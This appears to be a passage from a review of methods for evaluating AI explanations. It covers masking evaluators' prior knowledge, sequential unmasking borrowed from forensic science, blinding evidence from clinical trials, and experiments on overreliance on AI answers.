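Asking judges to reason step by step had mixed results. With random false references on science questions, it increased GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but with plausible false ones it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8. On the one summary tested, it also increased the drop caused by GPT-4.1's sensitivity to the earlier score from 0.43 to 0.63. Written reasoning can increase the effect of the judge's beliefs, or of a misleading cue, on the verdict.

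Kapetanovic and colleagues think the most direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant scores and labels out of the prompt. This also works for unnecessary opinions and references, but it cannot remove the judge's prior beliefs about the question.

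## Removing prior knowledge from the test material

Evaluators cannot unlearn what they know about a task, but researchers can change the test so that this knowledge no longer helps. This is called masking. Researchers either remove part of the material, such as the task's name, or build a task that nobody knows anything about. The table compares five masking methods.

| Method | What it hides | What can still leak | What the test loses |
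|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the task | What the model's outputs mean | The task itself, if examples make it easy to guess | Knowledge that people need to interpret the explanation |
| Remove class labels | Which answer the model gave | Words in the explanation that point to the label | The chance to notice an absurd answer |
| Choose an unfamiliar subject | The right answer | Hunches, and the expertise of a few participants | Relevance to expert users |
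| Invent a world | Facts about the setting | Familiar words and everyday assumptions | Often, a real model |
| Build a synthetic task | Everything except what the researchers teach | Ideas about how models and explanations work | The complexity of real data |

Hiding the task or the class labels can turn a test into a puzzle about what the labels mean, as happened in the Reverse Turing Test and when Poché and colleagues replaced class names with codes. Even if the names are also removed from the explanations, synonyms and descriptions can reveal them. For example, an explanation that mentions scalpels and operating theatres still suggests "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend always including an explanation that only leaks the label, as a baseline for real methods, and using tasks that AI evaluators cannot easily solve from their training.

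Even an unfamiliar label can carry unwanted meaning. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified flowers, mushrooms and cacti using neutral labels, for example by whether a flower had a scent. A label such as "poisonous" would have implied consequences and might have made people more cautious for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

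### Hidden labels in HIVE

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Participants saw explanations of a model's predictions but not the names of the predicted classes. With the names, they could have compared each one with the photograph and ignored the explanation. Some studies also limited prior knowledge by using photographs of birds from 200 species, which few laypeople can tell apart. Others used photographs of everyday objects.

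The studies covered four kinds of explanation. GradCAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small image patches to produce a heatmap for each class. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training images, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons as a series of yes-or-no decisions.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong predictions. The values of d′ and c come from applying the formulas in the first section to the pooled answers.

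| Explanation and photographs | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| GradCAM, objects | 70.8 | 55.2 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0 | 64.4 | 0.04 | −0.39 |

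When shown GradCAM explanations for bird images, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is better described as deference to the explanation, or to the model behind it. It cannot come from a prior belief about the answer, because participants did not know which answer the model had given. Hiding the gold answer from evaluators would not reduce this kind of error.

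The study cannot show whether participants deferred to the explanation or to the model, because no group judged predictions without explanations. With the labels hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may have assumed that a working model is usually right.

In the distinction task, which Kim and colleagues treat as the main test, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation. They had to pick the correct one, so they could not accept them all. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On birds that the model had identified correctly, participants picked the right prediction 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. On birds that the model had got wrong, accuracy was 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The researchers did not test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree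 on these birds.

Participants in the GradCAM and BagNet studies also had to say which of the four predictions the model had made. When the model misidentified a bird, participants using GradCAM identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct one. They could evidently learn something from the heatmaps about which answer the model preferred, but very little about whether that answer was right.

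For the everyday objects, Kim and colleagues repeated the distinction task, this time showing participants each photograph's gold label but not the labels of the four predictions. When the model was right, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. When the model was wrong, it fell from 30.0% to 27.2% with GradCAM but rose from 26.0% to 27.2% with BagNet. The researchers suggest that the label led participants to prefer heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, whether or not those heatmaps belonged to the right prediction. This is plausible, but with 50 people in each study, the difference between two of these figures has a margin of error of about 11 points.

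This comparison is close to the missing experiment in which only some evaluators learn the gold answer. However, participants chose a prediction rather than judging an explanation, and they could not check the model's answer against the gold one because the predictions' labels were hidden.

People thought well of the explanations despite these results. They rated their understanding of the method between "fair" and "good", and slightly lower after seeing their scores. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

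### Invented worlds

Some participants in a study that uses birds may be keen birdwatchers, and even those who know nothing about birds may have hunches about which features matter. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by using invented aliens. Participants were told that a machine had studied the aliens and worked out which foods each one liked or which medicines suited its symptoms. The explanation was a list of rules, such as one linking rainy weather and a grumpy alien to dairy or vegetables. Every question concerned a different alien, so that participants would not generalise from one to the next, and a dictionary listed which foods counted as grains or spices.

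Participants had to work out the machine's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would affect the recommendation. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. They recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

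Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, for both foods and medicines. Repeating terms did not significantly change this time, and none of the variations significantly affected accuracy. Of the 21 effects that were significant for foods or medicines, 19 clearly went in the same direction for both. This suggests that the findings do not depend on the story, although the two stories had the same logical structure.

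Some everyday knowledge remained useful. The foods were real, and Lage and colleagues gave each invented medicine the same initial as its class to make the medicines as easy to follow as the foods. The antibiotics, for example, were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin. A larger limitation is that the experiments involved no model. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules were true by definition, so the experiments measure how easily people can apply an explanation but not whether they would notice a false one.

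*Two4Two* also uses an invented world, but with a real model. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) created it because some participants know more than others about what natural images show. In an earlier study, some people had reasoned about particular pieces of horse-riding equipment. The software draws two abstract animals, each made of eight blocks, which differ in the position of their limbs. Researchers can plant a bias, for example by making one animal blue more often, and then train a model on the images. In a first test, 30 people inspected images sorted by the model's output. 83% recognised that the model used the limbs, but only 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias.

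In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used these animals to compare each of two kinds of explanation with a simple display of sorted images. Counterfactual explanations altered an image step by step to show what would change the model's output. Concept explanations highlighted regions that activated the same internal pattern in the model. Of 240 participants, the researchers kept 192 whose written answers showed they had understood the instructions. Each participant saw one kind of display and judged whether each of five features was relevant to the model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50%.

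| Display | All five features | Limbs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Block shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concept | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Counterfactual explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. They helped people find the colour bias, but the altered images also contained slight changes in the background, and 12 participants who noticed these changes concluded that the background was relevant. Concept explanations were worse than no explanation, since about four in five people who saw them wrongly thought that the model relied on the background.

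Participants' comments show prior beliefs that the invented animals could not remove. Many expected an explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. Others thought a feature could matter only if every image fitted the pattern, and most of them missed the colour bias. These are beliefs about how models and explanations work, and people can bring them to any subject.

Planting a bias in the images does not guarantee that the model will use it, so the researchers also tested the model by changing one feature at a time and counting how often its answer flipped. Changing the limbs flipped 41.7% of answers, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Bending the animal, which was supposed to be irrelevant, flipped 3.6%, almost as many as block shape. Unlike bending, though, changing block shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction. The answer key is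 therefore reliable for limbs and colour but less so for block shape.

### A task where domain knowledge cannot help

When researchers define the AI's decision rule, they know exactly how accurate each explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test whether people predict an AI better when its explanations are more faithful. Their 200 participants saw line charts, each combining a random path with one added peak or valley. The simulated AI called a chart "Class A" if the addition was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The random path had its own peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed only where to look, so they still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

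In one group, the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch of the chart. In the other three, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions correct (%) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
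| 100% | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so heatmaps with 70% overlap or less were of little use. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show.

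Earlier experiments on image tasks found no clear link between measures of faithfulness and people's performance. Baer and colleagues point out that people in those experiments could often make up for a poor explanation by looking at the image. Their own result shows that faithfulness can matter a great deal when people have no other information. It also shows that people often don't notice when faithfulness is lacking. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct heatmaps.

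Participants could not use domain knowledge, but they still had ideas about what matters in a chart. 126 of them named a wrong feature, such as the overall trend or how much the line varied. Some of those who saw shifted heatmaps may have been accurately describing what they saw, but 31 of the 126 had seen fully correct heatmaps.

This control meant using a simulated AI instead of a real model. The AI was always right, so a correct heatmap was correct about both the AI and the task. The study therefore cannot show whether people would recognise a bad rule if a faithful explanation revealed it. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

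### Known rules for descriptions of model parts

An evaluator who reads that part of a language model responds to "road transport" has no known correct answer to check this against. The evaluator can easily approve a description because it sounds like something a language model should contain. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides known answers by using more than 2,000 functions built to imitate parts of models. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and others respond to a topic or link facts, such as countries and their capitals. An AI system tests inputs on a function and then describes what the function does.

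The researchers score each description by testing it against the function's outputs, not by how convincing it is. If the AI system wrote its description as code, they run the code and compare its outputs with the function's. If the description is in words, an AI judge reads it and tries to pick which of three input-output pairs came from the function, which a good description should make easy. The judge does this ten times for each description.

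GPT-4, the strongest model tested in 2023, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, though newer models would probably do much better. On functions that rearrange letters, GPT-4 scored 82% for its descriptions in words, but its code reproduced only 23% of the functions. The descriptions in words were scored by a choice between three pairs, a test that vague or slightly wrong descriptions can pass more easily.

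Prior knowledge can still affect the results for functions based on real facts. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An AI system that tries Germany and Japan may guess the familiar rule and stop testing. Only two of the ten rounds involve the exception, so a description that omits it could still succeed in the other eight. An auditor looking for a hidden defect would need to score such exceptions separately, because the defect may appear only in those cases.

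Researchers can also use a published explanation of a real model as the answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that AI systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing, and that experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete. Newly generated functions prevent recall from memory, as long as researchers do not keep reusing the same public set.

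Researchers can also use an answer key to test the measures they rely on when they don't have one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines methods that search a model for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform a task. Using reference circuits for comparison, the study found that a standard faithfulness score can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size.

### Contamination or expertise?

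The main objection to masking is that people who rely on explanations usually know the subject. A doctor looking at a heatmap of a prostate scan knows where the prostate is and that dark areas may be tumours. The heatmap may be useful only to someone who knows this, in which case a test with laypeople or a task about fictional aliens doesn't measure how useful it is to doctors.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, gave this objection a formal basis. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x and g(x) the model's answer. The model makes an error when the two differ:

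z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Most explanations come from the model alone, so they can help people predict the model's output. But to recognise an error, people also need information about the correct answer, and if the explanation provides none, they have to rely on their own knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of the correct answers or the model's errors without some assumption about what people know.

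The researchers also ran experiments that controlled what prior knowledge participants could use. Participants agreed with the model more often when they could not use their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these results support their theory but do not directly prove it.

The GradCAM results fit the theory well. Participants could often tell which answer the model had chosen for a bird, but when that answer was wrong, they identified the right one no more often than by guessing. Hiding the labels and using unfamiliar birds had removed most of what they needed to spot an error. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how a bird expert would do, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would involve experts or real users. People can spot some flaws without expertise, such as a contradiction between two steps of a written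 rationale, but a heatmap cannot contain that kind of contradiction.

The same argument supports masking in forward prediction tasks, which require information only about g. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends simplified tests for general questions about an explanation's quality. It says the result should ideally not depend on whether the model's prediction was correct, and masking brings a test closer to that ideal.

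Masking is therefore a good test of whether an explanation conveys information about a model, but a poor test of whether experts can use it to catch mistakes. A good result in a masked test is strong evidence that the explanation is informative, while a bad result is weaker evidence that it isn't, because an explanation can be informative only to people who know what the labels mean.

A possible compromise is to instruct evaluators to limit their use of prior knowledge. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked evaluators to predict a model's answers by following its explanation wherever it applied, and to use their own knowledge only for what was missing. This lets evaluators use common sense, but they have to notice which premises they supplied themselves. In Park and colleagues' study, most people who read reasoning with a missing step reported no error, which suggests that noticing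 this is hard.

### Comparing masked and open groups

A better solution is to test the same explanations both ways. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to four groups, all predicting the same model's outputs for the same inputs. Two groups would be open, with the task described and the classes named, and two would be masked, with neither. One group of each kind would see the explanations. Let O₁ and O₀ be the average scores of the open groups with and without explanations, and M₁ and M₀ those of the masked groups. Then:

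gain when open = O₁ − O₀

gain when masked = M₁ − M₀

effect of knowledge on the gain = (O₁ − O₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

Suppose that explanations raise the score from 50% to 60% in the masked groups and from 55% to 75% in the open ones. The explanations then add 10 points for people who know nothing about the task and 20 points for people who do. With only open groups, evaluators would see the 20-point gain but not that half of it depended on prior knowledge.

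Researchers would still need to know whether the extra 10 points came from understanding the model. They can find out by separating the model's right and wrong outputs. If the model is right on exactly half the items, agreement with it in the open groups might rise from 85% to 90% on right outputs and from 25% to 60% on wrong ones, raising the total from 55% to 75%. Evaluators would then be using their knowledge to predict the model's mistakes, which is a legitimate use of expertise. If the explanations had only helped them find the correct answers, agreement might have risen to 95% on right outputs and fallen to 15% on wrong ones, leaving the total at 55%.

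To check that the masking works, researchers should confirm that the masked group without explanations scores near chance before seeing any of the model's outputs, and should ask masked evaluators at the end what they thought the task was. Film reviews would be poor material because many readers would guess that the model was judging whether the review was favourable. Masked and unmasked groups should also both see an uninformative explanation, such as random highlighting, as a control.

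The design needs many participants because measuring a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as measuring a single gain equally precisely. If scores varied about as much as in Baer and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, four groups of 50 would measure the difference to within about 11 points. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 250 people in each group.

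Comparing real experts with laypeople is difficult because the two groups differ in more than knowledge, and because masking may not work on experts. An ornithologist will recognise a bird even when its label is hidden. With an invented world, researchers could instead create expertise by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants the correct rules for classifying the animals. All participants would then receive explanations of a model that sometimes breaks those rules. The taught group would have the knowledge that Chen and colleagues consider necessary for finding errors, and any difference between the groups would come from the teaching. However, an hour of teaching is a poor substitute for years of practice, so a study of real experts would still have to follow.

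## Controlling when evaluators learn the answer

Researchers cannot mask the answer when evaluators need it to do their job. A doctor has to see a model's diagnosis before acting on it, and a researcher looking for the false step behind a wrong answer has to know that the answer is wrong. Researchers can still control when evaluators learn the answer and ask them to record a judgement beforehand.

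### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

A fingerprint examiner has to see both a crime-scene mark and a suspect's print to compare them. But after studying the print, the examiner may find its features in a smudged mark that had seemed unclear, and then count those features as evidence of a match. This circular reasoning contributed to a well-known error in 2004, when the FBI linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint that was not his. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), official findings about that reasoning partly led the FBI's laboratory to put more emphasis on a fixed order of work.

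*Sequential Unmasking* (2008), a letter about DNA evidence, had proposed such an order. Examiners analyse the crime-scene evidence and write down their findings before they see the suspect's sample. They can then change the analysis as often as they like if they document each change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because documenting a change makes possible bias visible but does not prevent it.

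Their version, linear sequential unmasking, adds limits on later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also ask examiners how confident they are in each initial judgement. Examiners could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but changing a confident one would require a blind review by a second examiner. If many of the first judgements are tentative, several examiners could analyse the mark separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

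In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the method to cover forensic decisions in general. Examiners still start with the evidence, then take the remaining information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist would examine the body first. These criteria can conflict, since a gold answer is highly relevant to whether a model made a mistake but is also the information most likely to bias a judgement of the model's reasoning. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the method to real cases.

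There is good evidence of the bias the method is meant to reduce. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the paper's own experiment, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, one of whom was randomly assigned a history of similar crimes. They judged that person to look more like the criminal and chose them as the match more often. These results show that context can distort a comparison, but not how many errors would be prevented by presenting information in a better order. Dror and colleagues' letter proposes a procedure but doesn't test it.

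### Five steps for a model's explanation

Suppose a model decides insurance claims. The policy covers damage from burst pipes unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days. One owner left home on 2 February, and a pipe burst on 14 March, 40 days later. The model rejects the claim and gives this reasoning: "The damage came from a burst pipe. The policy covers burst pipes. The owner was away at the time."

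The verdict is right, but the reasoning leaves out the 30-day rule. An evaluator who knows the policy and sees "reject" at the start may mentally fill in the rule without noticing. The table shows how sequential unmasking, with the verdict and gold answer in place of the suspect's print, could reveal this. The evaluator has the policy and the claim form throughout, and rates the reasoning from 1 (useless) to 7 (fully convincing).

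| Step | What the evaluator does | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rates the reasoning with the verdict removed and states their confidence | 5, fairly confident |
| 2 | Predicts the verdict from the reasoning | "Pay", 80% sure |
| 3 | Sees the model's verdict and rates the reasoning again | "Reject", 2 |
| 4 | Sees the gold answer and rates the reasoning again | "Reject", 4 |
| 5 | Reviews everything, gives a final rating and justifies any change | 2, "never mentions the 30-day rule" |

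The wrong prediction at step 2 suggests that the reasoning does not support the verdict. Correct predictions are evidence that it does only if evaluators who read the reasoning predict more accurately than a second group who predict the verdict from the policy and claim form alone.

The change in rating from step 1 to step 3 measures the effect of seeing the verdict. Here the rating falls for a good reason, because the evaluator can now see that the verdict does not follow from the argument. If the rating had risen, the evaluator might have understood the argument better, or might simply have agreed with the verdict.

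Between steps 3 and 4, the reasoning and the verdict stay the same, and the evaluator learns only that the verdict is right. The rise in the rating from 2 to 4 is therefore the best measure of the effect of outcome knowledge. Some of the rise may be legitimate, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. Some evaluators should rate the reasoning again at step 4 without seeing the gold answer, because people sometimes change their minds just from rereading.

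At step 5, the evaluator has to point to something in the explanation to justify a change. The missing rule is a good justification for returning to 2. If the evaluator had stayed at 4 and given no reason except that the model was right, the record would show that too. A second evaluator who has not seen the gold answer could review any reversal of a confident first judgement, following Dror and colleagues.

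A single rating proves little, but having evaluators rate a set of explanations known to be sound or flawed gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate at each step. Suppose all the verdicts are right, and evaluators accept 80% of the sound explanations and 40% of the flawed ones at step 3, then 90% and 60% at step 4. By the formulas in the first section, d′ hardly changes (1.09, then 1.03), while c falls from −0.29 to −0.77. Learning that the verdicts were right made these evaluators more lenient but not much worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. A real test should also include wrong verdicts, because otherwise evaluators will soon guess what step 4 will reveal.

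### When the reasoning states the verdict

Many explanations state the verdict, usually in the last sentence. Forensic examiners have a similar problem with handwriting and voice samples, because the meaning of the words can bias them. The simplest solution for an explanation is to remove the last sentence and restore it at step 3. If the verdict also appears earlier, researchers can replace each mention with a neutral phrase such as "this decision". They should also replace mentions of the alternatives, because an explanation that still mentions "pay" but never "reject" reveals that the verdict was "reject".

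Some explanations argue for the verdict from the first line, so researchers would have to rewrite them to hide the verdict. A person or model rewriting them might fill a gap in the argument or create one, so someone would need to compare the two versions closely. When rewriting would change the argument, it is better to start at step 3 and report those explanations separately. Leaving them out would limit the test to explanations that reach their verdict late.

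Good reasoning should let evaluators work out the verdict, so a correct guess does not prove that the editing failed. To check the editing, researchers could ask a few people outside the study to guess the verdict and underline the words that gave it away. The editing has worked if they underline the facts of the case rather than words like "unfortunately".

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

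Clinical trials provide some of the best measurements of what blinding achieves. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The blinded assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received.

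For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, the odds of treatment failure in the group that received the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 favours the new treatment. They then compared the two kinds of assessor:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

Across 21 trials with 4,391 patients, this ratio averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51, which makes the treatment look much better.

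A few judgements were enough to produce this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between them. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups, so they were lenient towards all patients but especially those given the new treatment. Similarly, evaluators could agree about most explanations and still disagree about which of two explanation methods is better.

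Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found a similar bias when assessors rated outcomes on scales, such as scales of illness severity. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% (confidence interval 14% to 230%).

The assessors sometimes differed in more than blinding. In some of these trials, the unblinded assessor was the clinician who had given the treatment and who examined the patient in person, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. Such a clinician may want the treatment to succeed, which could account for part of the bias. The researchers checked for five such problems and found no clear effect, but every trial in the 2012 review had at least one of them. To limit their own bias, the researchers had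 colleagues score the trials for these problems, mostly from copies with the relevant results blanked out.

### Why a larger study found no average effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found a different result. The study, known as MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses that each combined trials with and without blinding, so it compared different trials, whereas the earlier reviews compared assessors within the same trial. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded assessors was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials in 46 of the meta-analyses. The study also found no sign of more bias where outcomes depended more on the assessor's judgement. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, though both estimates were imprecise.

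Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.64 and 1.01, since MetaBLIND's interval excludes an average bias as large as 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues offer several other explanations:

- Trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways. Trials that resemble everyday practice may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide the bias. The researchers point out, however, that other flaws in unblinded trials would usually make the effect of blinding look larger.
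- Some assessors described as blinded may have worked out which treatment a patient had received, and some reports may have described the blinding wrongly. Either would make the two groups of trials more alike.
- The study had to leave out fields where every trial uses blinding, which may be the fields where it matters most.
- Trials with both kinds of assessor are rare, so the earlier results may not apply to trials in general.

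Opposite biases may also have cancelled out. In the 2012 review, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials. The highest value came from a trial comparing a new oral drug with an intravenous version, in which the unblinded assessors appear to have favoured the older treatment. MetaBLIND had too little data to tell whether results vary more without blinding.

Other reviews have found the same split. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports a ratio of 1.01 from comparisons between trials, but clear exaggeration from comparisons within them. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, trusted the comparisons within trials more. These comparisons are also more like judging explanations, because they show how knowledge changes assessments of the same material. They are good evidence that unblinded assessors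 can be badly biased, but MetaBLIND is a reason to doubt that they usually are. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warned in 2012 against using their average to correct unblinded results, since the bias in any one trial could be much larger or go the other way.

### Blind analysis in physics

The people who analyse a study's results can also be biased. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis, a practice already used in parts of physics. Analysts decide which data to exclude, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes. If they can see the result, they may check it more thoroughly when it surprises them.

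In a blind analysis, a colleague or a computer program first disguises the data, for instance by adding a secret number to every measurement or swapping the labels of the experimental groups. The analysts make their decisions using the disguised data, then remove the disguise and accept the result those decisions produce.

González and colleagues left out each participant's first 15 questions, and this decision affected which of two highlighting methods came out ahead. Hiding the methods' names and pooling their results could have helped. The researchers could still have seen that participants improved with practice, but not which method would benefit from the cut-off.

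MacCoun and Perlmutter make a reasonable argument for blind analysis, but they do not measure how much bias it removes. It also cannot correct biased ratings once evaluators have given them. A study of explanations may need to hide the answer from evaluators and the method names from analysts.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. In one design, participants made a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In two others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

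Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Because the main result combines three designs, it does not show how much answering first contributed.

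Answering before seeing the model's answer did not prevent bias in an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026). They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then researched the question online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its claims, but these made no overall difference.

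Because everyone gave an estimate first, the experiment cannot tell us whether this helped a little. But it showed that the method has limits when people know almost nothing about the subject. Someone who starts at 50% has no view of their own to weigh against the AI's, and may look for evidence that the AI is right.

Evaluators' first answers are still useful as a record of what they already knew. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge for the factual questions they could answer and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy can raise accuracy even if people cannot spot the chatbot's mistakes. Recording participants' own answers and confidence before they saw the chatbot's answers would show whether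 they had caught any errors on questions they could not already answer.

The evidence on asking AI judges to solve a problem first is also weak, as the section on AI judges explained.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Evaluators can also see the answer from the start, along with arguments on both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, tested this on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the questions. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones from an AI system and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

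Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
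| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides, and their d′ was slightly higher. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than no explanation did.

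Unlike the others, the two-sided explanation raised d′ without making people more lenient. That would be valuable wherever accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But the fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements and the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about 14 points.

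The two-sided explanation may even have distracted participants who said they knew the answer immediately. They judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, but only 61.5% of the time with arguments on both sides. Participants who thought they could solve the question given time did better with both sides, judging 64.0% correctly compared with 47.4% without an explanation. The first comparison probably involves very few answers, so it is only weak evidence of distraction.

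Weak objections are another risk. For one question, the AI had correctly calculated an integral. The argument against its answer was a list of possible mistakes, such as getting −1 for a value that should be 1, with no claim that the AI had made any of them. Objections like these apply to almost any calculation, so they cannot help a reader decide whether this one is right.

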